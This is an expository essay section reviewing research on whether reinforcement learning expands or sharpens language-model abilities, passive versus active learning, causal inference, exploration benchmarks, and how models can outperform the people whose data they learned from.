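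### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or sharpens them

Language models are almost always pretrained on human text before reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning then adds. It may enable the model to find solutions that the base model could not, or it may only make the model more reliable at producing solutions that the base model could already find.

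The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the puzzle without the gap, pass@1 is about 1 per cent and pass@256 is about 95 per cent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, drew these curves for models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models solved more once k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

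A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent, and training raises A to 90 per cent but lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent. But with seven attempts per problem, the base model is slightly ahead, and with 256 it solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model still solves only A.

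A model that writes hundreds of answers may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 it rarely solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model is weaker, because they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers for only two competition problems. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation increased the share of problems solved at every number of attempts they tested.

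Newer work has reproduced the crossing without settling what it means. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 and calls the result decisive. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives the crossing mathematically, as a tradeoff for better single attempts. It assumes that training only shifts weight among a fixed list of strategies shared across problems, which rules out discovering a new one.

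The idea that an ability was "already there" is also somewhat imprecise, because a base model gives almost any text some probability, including the solution to the puzzle with the missing step. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would succeed with an astronomically large k, but reply that their base models succeed within 1,024 attempts, which is too few for luck to explain. Still, someone without an answer key can't pick out the one good answer in a thousand, so reinforcement learning provides a large practical gain by making it the usual answer. The crossing suggests that pretraining had already done most of the exploring on these problems.

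The best-known reply is ProRL (2025), which claims that much longer training does expand the set of problems a model can solve. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested a later version, ProRL v2, and 19 other released models. Each model had eight attempts at each physics or mathematics problem, with a fixed limit on answer length. Yang split each gain into three parts: finishing more answers within the limit, getting finished answers right more often, and solving problems that the base model had finished and got wrong all eight times. The third part, after subtracting the reverse cases, was at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. For ProRL v2 on physics, at the length limit used in its training, the whole gain came from finishing more answers.

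A model that fails eight times may still be able to solve a problem, so Yang gave the base models 56 more attempts at each of 121 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. The base models solved 87 of them. On another 22, the trained models' success did not recur, and on 9 the answers differed only in form. That left 3 problems where the difference was in the physics. In a separate sample, the step that made the trained model's answer right also appeared somewhere in the base model's attempts in all 26 cases examined, though the base model often failed to carry it through.

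This is the most careful evidence for sharpening so far, but it comes from a single-author preprint, and distillation had already broadened the models tested before reinforcement learning began. It is weaker evidence about what trial and error can add to a model that has only been pretrained.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gets closer to that question, because its experimenters controlled the pretraining data and so knew what the model had seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining. It brought no such gain on tasks that pretraining had already covered or on tasks far beyond it. The puzzle would lead us to expect this, since reinforcement learning has little left to find when successes are common and almost nothing to reinforce when they are extremely rare.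 So reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least in a controlled setting, but mostly ones just beyond those the model gained in pretraining.

Cai and colleagues tried to move that edge. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve, then trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them before starting reinforcement learning. They did this three times, moving on to harder problems as the model improved. Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests ended 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it half a point below. A few dozen solutions to problems at the limit of the model's ability were enough for trial and error to improve it again. But the teacher supplied the new steps, so this is also a case of free-riding.

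Where worked solutions are plentiful, the model's own attempts may add very little. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) found that training on 1,200 correct demonstrations brought a model to 78.5 per cent on the hard part of their test. Fifteen steps of reinforcement learning from the base model moved it from 31.1 to 31.4 per cent. Sixty steps after the demonstrations produced no detectable gain on familiar problems and about a third of a percentage point on unfamiliar ones. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every attempt, so GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, had few differences to learn from.

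## Learning to act and experiment from other agents' records

Copying a record of someone's actions is less reliable than copying a worked solution in mathematics, which stays correct whoever copies it. Each recorded action suited the situation that person had reached, and a copier who makes a mistake ends up in a different situation. Gwern's Go program had this problem with ladders, which rarely appeared in the games it learned from because good players avoid them.

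The three-copy test proposed earlier included one copy of the model that trains on exactly the data another copy chose. Psychologists call this a yoked design. Richard Held and Alan Hein used one in 1963, when they attached two kittens to a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements by sight.

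### Two networks with the same experience

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the kitten experiment to two neural networks learning to play Atari games. Each network estimates how many points each available action will eventually lead to, and its agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random one. One agent was active and the other passive, and only the active agent's play produced training data. Both networks trained on the same batches in the same order during 200 million steps of play. The passive agent played only when the experimenters measured its score.

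The passive agents generally did much worse than the active ones, both across 57 Atari games and in several simpler control tasks. Pong was an exception, since it has only three actions and a wrong one often does no lasting harm. After 100 million steps, the active and passive networks ranked different actions highest in more than three-quarters of situations on average, although they tended to assign similar values to the actions the active agent usually took.

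Suppose that moving left in some position is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 2, but a network estimates 12 for moving right. If the active network makes this mistake, its agent moves right and collects 2 points, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. If the passive network makes it, the data contain almost only leftward moves, because the active agent correctly moves left. The estimate of 12 therefore goes uncorrected, and the passive agent moves right when it plays. Picking the action with the highest estimate adds to the problem, since it favours whichever action the network overrates most.

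Ostrovski and colleagues considered three causes. The first was bootstrapping, in which a network's training target for an action includes its own estimate of future reward, so errors can compound. When they trained the passive network on the active network's targets instead, the overestimation stopped, but the passive agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the problem but is not its main cause.

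The evidence was stronger for the other two causes in combination, that the data include too few of the inferior actions and that a neural network generalizes badly to the missing ones. When the active agent made random moves more often, the passive agent came closer to matching it. Making the game less predictable had no such effect, because it added no new actions to the data. Wider networks narrowed the gap between the agents in simple control tasks, and deeper ones tended to widen it. When the passive network shared every layer but the last with the active one, it performed equally well.

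In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers trained one agent normally and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on those games. Although the copy started out identical to the player that produced its data, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. The same thing happened when the copy was trained only to predict the score that followed each recorded action, even though its predictions on the recorded games improved.

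The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50 per cent.

This is evidence for the agent advantage on the terms set earlier, because two learners had the same data and the one that produced it learned more. The active agent learned more because its play exposed its own mistakes, not because it chose informative experiments. It explored only by making occasional random moves. The data that expose an agent's mistakes depend on what it currently gets wrong, so a record made earlier isn't guaranteed to contain them.

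It is less clear how far the result applies to language models. Pretraining imitates the record rather than picking the action with the highest estimated value, so wild overestimates are less likely to dominate. The size of the record also matters. The networks drew on only the latest million steps at any time, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect this is why earlier work with a full set of 200 million steps found passive learning much more successful. Keeping more steps helped somewhat in their own experiments, but mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.

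In a variant closer to learning from text, the researchers trained the passive network to reproduce all of the active network's estimates, including those for actions the active agent did not take. The gap became much smaller and in some games closed entirely. A chess annotator provides similar information when she explains why a tempting capture would have lost. The moves alone don't include this information, so a learner who reads the commentary may not need to try the capture to learn that it loses.

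Yoked experiments with people suggest a similar explanation. Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis (2014) had participants learn to sort objects into categories, either by choosing examples or by watching the examples another participant had chosen. Choosing helped for some kinds of category but not for others. They attribute this to people choosing examples that test their own guess, which are less useful to an observer with a different guess.

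### Why errors of imitation can grow with the square of the task

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses a simple bound to describe another difficulty for a learner that only copies an expert.

Suppose a task has T steps, and the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, and every action after that is wrong too. The first mistake happens at step t with probability at most ε, and it then costs at most T − t + 1 wrong actions. Adding these up gives

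ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

which is never more than T²ε. If each wrong action costs at most 1 point, this also limits how far the learner falls behind the expert.

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a learner that never recovers from a mistake makes about 4.9 wrong moves on average in a task of 100 steps. In a task of 200 steps it makes about 18.8, nearly four times as many. A learner that recovers at once makes 0.1 in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one. A test on the expert's own recordings gives both learners the same score, because the recordings contain only situations that follow the expert's correct moves.

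Quadratic growth is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues cite problems in which it really happens. Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner, and go back to step 2.

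The error rate ε is now measured in situations that the learner itself reaches. The extra cost falls from T²ε to about uTε, plus a constant, where u is the most that a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover from any mistake in a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But if a mistake can't be undone, like driving off a cliff, the expert can't help much afterwards. Then u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

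Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. Extra laps by a human expert didn't improve the ordinary imitator, because the laps were too similar and none showed how to recover from a bad line. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles, a position the expert had never needed to escape. DAgger learned to get free, and in its best version Mario travelled 3,030 units on average through stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

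DAgger made less difference in a handwriting test, where a program read a word letter by letter and used each guess to help with the next. Training it with the correct previous letter gave 83.6 per cent accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5 per cent. The gain was small because the previous guess was only a small part of the information the program had about each letter.

A language model generating text faces a problem similar to the handwriting task, since each word it writes becomes part of what it reads next. Its errors compound less when its training text frequently shows people noticing and correcting mistakes, as programming forums often do. The T²ε bound therefore doesn't rule out learning passively from text, but it does explain why more text by competent people who never make mistakes may not help a model recover from its own.

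DAgger also divides the labour between learner and teacher, which the free-riding debate usually ignores. The learner acts only to find out where it goes wrong, and the teacher supplies the knowledge of what to do there. The teacher must be a person or a program that can respond to the learner, because a finished record can't provide guidance on new situations.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Sometimes even the expert doesn't know what an action would do. Statisticians distinguish observing a variable's value from intervening to set it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical drug.

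A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, but nobody can observe the resistance directly. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Almost all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors mostly give the drug to people with high blood pressure.

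If the doctors treated all 1,000 patients, only the 250 resistant patients would survive, whereas 400 would survive if they treated no one. Yet the drug looks excellent in the doctors' records. They treat 290 patients, of whom 215 (74 per cent) survive, while 227 (32 per cent) of the 710 untreated patients survive.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist after whom the chapter names its hierarchy, separates three kinds of question here:

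- Observation, or seeing: how likely is a patient to survive, given that she took the drug? The answer is 74 per cent, written P(survive | drug).
- Intervention, or doing: how likely is a patient to survive if we give the drug to everyone? The answer is 25 per cent, written P(survive | do(drug)).
- Counterfactual, or imagining: of the patients who went untreated and died, how many would the drug have saved? The answer is about 2 per cent.

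No experiment could measure the last figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have already died. The figure also gives a fairer picture of the doctors, who were withholding the drug from people it would almost never have helped. Their practice saves 442 patients in 1,000, more than treating everyone or no one would.

The chapter's main theorem is, roughly, that data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher level. Bareinboim and colleagues summarise this with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes-in, no causes-out". Suppose doctors at a second hospital give the drug to 29 per cent of patients by lot, nobody has any hidden resistance, and the drug raises the chance of survival from 32 to 74 per cent. The counts of treated and untreated survivors would be the same at both hospitals, apart from chance variation. Yet if everyone were treated,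 about 741 patients in 1,000 would survive at the second hospital and 250 at the first. Neither more records of the same kind nor a faster computer would reveal this difference.

The theorem doesn't rule out a correct answer for someone who already knows part of the causal story. Suppose we learn that the first hospital's doctors choose whom to treat based on blood pressure and otherwise at random. We can then analyse patients with high and normal blood pressure separately. Among treated patients, all those with high blood pressure survive, as do 1.6 per cent of those with normal blood pressure. Weighting these rates by the two groups' shares of all patients, 23.75 and 76.25 per cent, gives 25 per cent, which is the correct survival rate if everyone were treated. A table of patients doesn't contain the doctors' rule, but a person could easily write it down in a sentence.

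### Text that reports interventions

Text is a special case because it can report the results of interventions. Pearl has argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, remains at the level of association. This describes a network trained on the hospital's table well. But medical journals also report trials in which researchers assign the drug at random. A reader who learns that 125 of 500 patients survived with the drug and 200 of 500 without it knows the result of an intervention without having carried one out.

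Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that experimental results remain interventional data for someone who only reads about the experiment. "Passive" describes how the learner got the data and "observational" describes how the data arose, so a passive learner can have interventional data if someone else did the intervening. The theorem rules out inferring effects that nobody has tested and that background knowledge doesn't settle.

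A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that the model understands any of it. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, its training text contained correlations between statements of causal facts. They describe the source of this text with a "meta" causal model, whose variables encode facts about other causal models. For example, the answer "yes" tends to follow the question of whether heat melts ice. A model can learn this pattern without representing heat as something one could apply to the ice. On this reading, language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data", and the paper adds that the models it tested were weak even at reciting.

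This is the free-riding argument applied to causes, and it is quite a plausible explanation of how a model knows that heat melts ice. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer also learned it from other people. Willig and others went further in a related paper, which Lampinen and colleagues quote, and concluded that one can't expect any generalisation of causal ability. This can be tested, since it implies that a passively trained system will fail on a causal link that its training data never contained.

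### Passive training in how to experiment

Lampinen and colleagues argue that a learner could, in principle, learn to do science by reading about other people's experiments. Suppose the training data show an expert who first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first part is a fixed routine, so the learner can repeat it in a new system without understanding that system. It then has the information it needs and must use it as the expert did.

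The experiment used a small artificial world of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The pattern of influences changed every episode. The agent had five steps to set variables and watch the effects, and then had to make one variable as large as possible. It learned entirely by imitating recordings of an optimal expert.

In the training recordings, D never influenced E, directly or indirectly. In the test, the agent had to maximise E, and D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E. The trained agent found this new link by experimenting and used it to earn close to the best possible rewards. An agent that only repeated causal facts from its training data would have left D alone.

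A simpler rule could have produced some of this success, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value of E so far. Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of this rule, another based on the largest change in the target, and two based on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's more often than those of any of these rules. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination marked in training.

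Other tasks used images. An agent saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and picking one up earned a reward only if it was unique in one particular property. In each of three trials, the agent could change an object with a "magic wand", then pick it up to see whether it earned the reward. The agent then had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different property. Agents trained on recordings coped with new combinations of features, and with starting arrangements harder than any in their training data.

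These agents also learned to predict written explanations, for example that an object was correct because of its unique shape. They learned less readily without the explanations. In one experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards could not show which property mattered. When the experimenters later separated the three properties, the agents chose objects by the one the explanations had mentioned. The explanations gave them information they would otherwise have needed an experiment to get, much as the sentence about the doctors' rule did in the hospital case.

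Lampinen and colleagues also put the task into words and gave it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the correct property was always one of the first two and never the third. Chinchilla could then identify the third property when it was correct, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had picked examples that worked well for the first two properties, so the result shows what a passive learner can do with a good prompt rather than how Chinchilla would behave without one.

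### What the need to intervene concedes

All of these results depend on the agent being able to intervene in the new system. In a follow-up to the five-variable experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found that only observing the system wasn't enough. Each side of the free-riding debate can cite part of this result as support.

Defenders of the agent advantage are right about facts. The training data didn't show that D influenced E, and the agent couldn't have inferred it from them. It found out by setting D and observing E. The recordings also came from an expert who had experimented, so active learners supplied the information both in the training data and afterward.

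The passive learner acquired a method for finding new causes as well as knowledge of causes already found. At least for these tasks, then, a learner can acquire the ability to explore without exploring. If the result extends to richer settings, a model could free-ride on existing records to learn scientific method and would need to interact with the world only to make particular measurements.

It is also unclear whether the learner must make those measurements itself. A yoked version would test this by having one trained agent experiment on a new system while another watches, then comparing how well each reaches the goal. If they did equally well, the proviso would require only an experimenter, who could be a person. The tandem results give some reason to expect a difference, but mainly for learners that are still adjusting their estimates from the data.

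The experiments are easy in ways that favour passive learning. The agent never ran out of new expert recordings, whereas complete logs of real experiments, including unsuccessful ones, are scarce. The systems were small, with no feedback loops and few possible actions. Setting each of five variables once is not exploration in the narrow sense used here, because the second test doesn't depend on the result of the first. The agent with ten variables adapted to a cue rather than to a surprise. Lampinen and colleagues expect that active training will generally produce more robust causal strategies, and they did not claim that passive learning is as good.

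### How well language models explore

A better test of whether models have learned to explore is to let them choose their own actions in an unfamiliar environment. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a game where players combine elements such as water and earth to discover new ones. Most of the models did worse than human players. The exception was o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

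A player in this game has two sensible reasons to pick an element. One is uncertainty, which favours elements whose combinations the player knows little about. The other, which psychologists call empowerment, favours elements likely to open up many further combinations. People balanced the two, while the more traditional models relied mainly on uncertainty. Pan and colleagues found that uncertainty appeared in models' earlier layers and empowerment in later ones. They suggest that the models settle on a choice before empowerment has much influence. This fits with their observation that a DeepSeek model, whose long, repetitive reasoning went back over past trials, explored in a more human-like way.

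The game is an imperfect test of exploration because a model could do well by remembering recipes that players have published online or by guessing the many that follow common sense. Most models still did worse than people, which is more striking given these shortcuts, though the models tested were from 2024 and early 2025.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration more directly. They placed models in three text-based worlds, one with household tasks, one with simple science and one with crafting recipes, and told them only to find out as much as they could within 100 steps. They scored each model by the share of a fixed list of places, objects and possible actions that it discovered. To see whether the discoveries were useful, they gave each model's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much its success at later tasks changed.

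| Explorer | Share of the list discovered | Change in the small model's success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, found most of what there was to find, so it would be wrong to say that language models in general can't explore. The small models often stopped early or repeated themselves, and their notes made the next model slightly worse. Coverage doesn't perfectly predict how useful a model's notes are, since Qwen3-4B found less after training on tasks, but its notes did less harm.

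Ye and colleagues call the usual failure premature exploitation, in which an agent acts on its existing assumptions before checking whether they hold in its current environment. This is a hidden drawback of free-riding. A model trained on descriptions of thousands of kitchens will tend to look for a mug in the cupboards. That is usually the right place, so the model has little reason to explore. But if the mug is somewhere unusual, an agent without that training might find it sooner.

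Reinforcement learning that rewarded only task success made both small Qwen models explore less, presumably because it rewarded the shortest known route to the goal. This result depended on the reward, so it doesn't show that active training harms exploration in general. The researchers also trained the models with one exploration attempt for every five task attempts, and rewarded the exploration attempts for how much of the list they covered. Qwen3-4B's average task success then rose to 77.2 per cent, compared with 73.9 per cent after ordinary task training. Letting it explore before each task raised the figure to 79.5 per cent, whereas the model trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first.

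Agents whose training included exploration also failed differently. In failed attempts by agents trained only on tasks, 63.4 per cent of actions were repeats, and the agents never recovered from an error. With exploration in training, the repeat rate was 24.9 per cent and the recovery rate 20.1 per cent. Ordinary imitation leaves the same mistakes uncorrected in the kart game, and in both cases the agents improved by encountering their own failures during training.

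The reward requires somebody to know what is in a world before listing the things to find there. Ye and colleagues could do that for a simulated kitchen, but a chemist who wants a model to explore an unknown family of resins has no such list. She would have to hope that a habit of exploring, learned in worlds people already understood, carries over to the resins. Ye and colleagues also tested models on altered versions of the household world, with objects moved and the conditions for some actions changed. The results are mildly encouraging, since performance fell the least for the model trained to explore.

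## Outperforming the people who wrote the data without new data

A language model learns from many people's judgments at once, and a crowd's combined judgment can be more accurate than that of any member. The model might therefore outperform the people who wrote its training data, contrary to Gwern's claim that text models cannot improve on that data. The claim seems more plausible for a model that imitates a single mediocre judge, since a perfect imitation would be equally mediocre.

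### Outvoting individual mistakes

Suppose 25 people judge whether a batch of resin will set, and each of them is right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least 13 of them are right is

Σ C(25, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.846, for k from 13 to 25

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 25. The majority is therefore right about 85 per cent of the time, although no member does better than 60. With 101 judges the figure is about 98 per cent.

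All of the gain depends on the judges being independent. If all 25 look up the answer in the same handbook, they are right or wrong together, and the vote is right 60 per cent of the time. In a milder case, a misconception affects a quarter of the questions, and each judge is right 70 per cent of the time on ordinary questions and 30 per cent on misleading ones, which still averages 60. The majority is then right about 74 per cent of the time overall, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 75. On the misleading questions the majority is right less than 2 per cent of the time, so a single judge chosen at random would be more reliable.

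Pretraining on such judgments doesn't by itself make a model always give the majority answer. If 60 per cent of the recorded answers to a question are "it sets", a well-trained model gives that answer a probability of 0.6, and sampling from its probabilities reproduces the average judge. Developers can change this with a setting called temperature, τ, which raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the majority answer's probability rises from 60 to 69 per cent, and at 0.1 it reaches 98 per cent.

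In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess. They took about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess server, and trained three models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written list of moves. The researchers didn't give it the rules or the players' ratings and, unlike a program that plays against itself, it had no new games to learn from. They then rated each model by having it play against the chess engine Stockfish.

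At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of around 1500, though one passage gives the first model's rating as nearer 1450. At ordinary temperatures they didn't exceed their caps, and the model capped at 1500 never exceeded its cap.

Lowering the temperature improved the weakest-trained model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, where it could exceed 5 points. We would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. Players blunder in different ways, so the sensible move usually remains the most common one.

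To explain why the third model failed, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. If all players below 1500 miss the same long-range plans, a vote among them won't find those plans. Consistent with this, the moves people chose in common positions varied least in the dataset capped at 1500. The evidence is thin, because there were only three datasets, which differed in skill as well as variety, and the measure of variety left out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat.

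The mathematics of the condition is firmer. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all sources are equally likely to answer any given question, a model that exactly reproduces their average probabilities can't beat the best of them, since an average never exceeds the largest number in it. They also prove that a model trained on a single source can beat that source at a low enough temperature, provided the source's mistakes are random. So the data need varied errors, which usually come from many people but could come from one erratic person.

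They caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. A rating of 1500 is ordinary on Lichess, and the best players there are rated more than a thousand points higher.

### Finding the right source, and joining two of them

Models correctly answer many questions that most people get wrong because of shared misconceptions. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the vote skill denoising and explain these correct answers by two other routes. In skill selection, the model reproduces the answer of whichever writer knows the subject. In skill generalization, it combines facts that no single writer had together.

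They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about invented people and places, so the language models trained on those paragraphs couldn't already know the facts. For denoising, each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest, yet a model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. This worked because the wrong answers were scattered over many names, so about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 mostly disagreed with each other. A vote on yes-or-no questions would have failed, since most of the experts would have agreed on the wrong answer.

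Selection works through who writes how much. Imagine one chemist who is right about resins 90 per cent of the time and 24 laymen who are right 30 per cent of the time. If everyone writes equally often, only about 32 per cent of the statements about resins are true, and a vote would make things worse. If the chemist writes four-fifths of what there is on the subject, the share rises to 78 per cent. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

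E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well an expert does on a question, g is the share of the text on that question which the expert wrote, and E is the average over all questions. In words, the better expert on a topic has to be the one who writes more about it. When the simulated experts kept to their subjects, the model became almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts.

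That condition probably holds for polymer chemistry, which laymen rarely discuss. It is much shakier for diets or investments.

Generalization was harder. Suppose one expert knows who founded a town and another knows where that person was born. The model is tested on where the town's founder was born, which neither expert could answer. The trained model knew nearly all the single facts and had seen 80,000 examples of such two-step questions that lay within one expert's knowledge. It got only 34 per cent of the new combinations right, compared with 20 per cent for a crude guess based on which names tend to occur together. Rewording the single facts in various ways raised this to 37 per cent. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, such as the founder's name, raised it above 60 per cent.

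Writing out the steps helps because each step is then a fact that some expert had stated, so the model is again selecting. The result also suggests that a model leaves much of what it could combine unused until someone asks the right question in the right way. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model would acquire an ability that isn't a mixture of its sources' abilities.

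### A discovery made in the library

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, provided the classic example of joining published facts to form a new hypothesis. He noticed that two groups of medical articles seemed related. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white in the cold as the small arteries close, tend to have viscous blood and sticky platelets. Researchers in the two fields didn't cite each other. Swanson, who had no laboratory or patients, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

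He called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". Usually, one literature shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C, which suggests that A may affect C. This inference isn't a deduction, because fish oil could thin the blood too little to matter, or have some other effect that cancels the benefit. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil did delay the attacks in patients with the primary form of the syndrome, but not in those whose attacks were due to another disease, a difference that Swanson's chain gave no reason to expect.

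There are also far too many chains. If a substance affects 20 bodily processes and each process is involved in 50 diseases, there are up to 1,000 possible treatments, nearly all of them worthless. A reader needs a sense of which links are plausible to find the useful ones, which raises the question of how well models predict results.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists altered the results in 200 of them, for example by changing "increases" to "decreases", and left the background and methods unchanged. Test-takers had to pick the real abstract from each pair. The researchers counted the version with lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language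 model predicts a text, as the model's choice. Models averaged 81.4 per cent accuracy and 171 human experts averaged 63.4 per cent. Counting only the people who claimed the most expertise on a given item raised the human score to 66.2 per cent.

The models hadn't simply memorised the abstracts. They did no better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated beforehand, and a small model trained from scratch on older neuroscience articles also beat the experts. Spotting oddly worded edits wasn't enough either, since the models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also did well on BrainBench, which suggests that they pick up statistical regularities of the field without reading it in anything like the way a scientist does.

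Scientists write an abstract after they know the result and choose the background to suit it, so the first few sentences of a BrainBench abstract may hint at the result. BrainBench also uses the published result as the correct answer. In a field that publishes as selectively as the antidepressant trials did, a model could score well by learning which results get published.

Item difficulty correlated strongly between models (0.75) but only weakly between models and people (0.15). By the same reasoning as with the 25 judges, adding a second model's opinion to the first helps rather little, while adding a neuroscientist's helps more than you would expect from her lower score.

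Picking one of two results is much easier than predicting one. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) collected 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all published after March 2025, and asked for the outcome as a multiple choice, a number or an explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and human experts about 20. The experts, however, could tell which outcomes they were able to predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on experiments they judged unpredictable without running them to about 80 per cent on those they judged predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent whatever confidence they reported. A laboratory therefore can't tell which of the models' predictions to trust, which makes the predictions hard to use even where the models beat the experts' average.

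Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, which turned 4,760 recent scientific advances into forecasting questions. GPT-5.4 picked the real mechanism for an advance from four candidates 79.2 per cent of the time. When asked whether a stated advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49.1 per cent of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57 per cent of the time. Part of this failure may be due to the question, because whether a particular finding about opioid receptors appears by December depends on which laboratory decided to look for it, and the literature contains little information about that.

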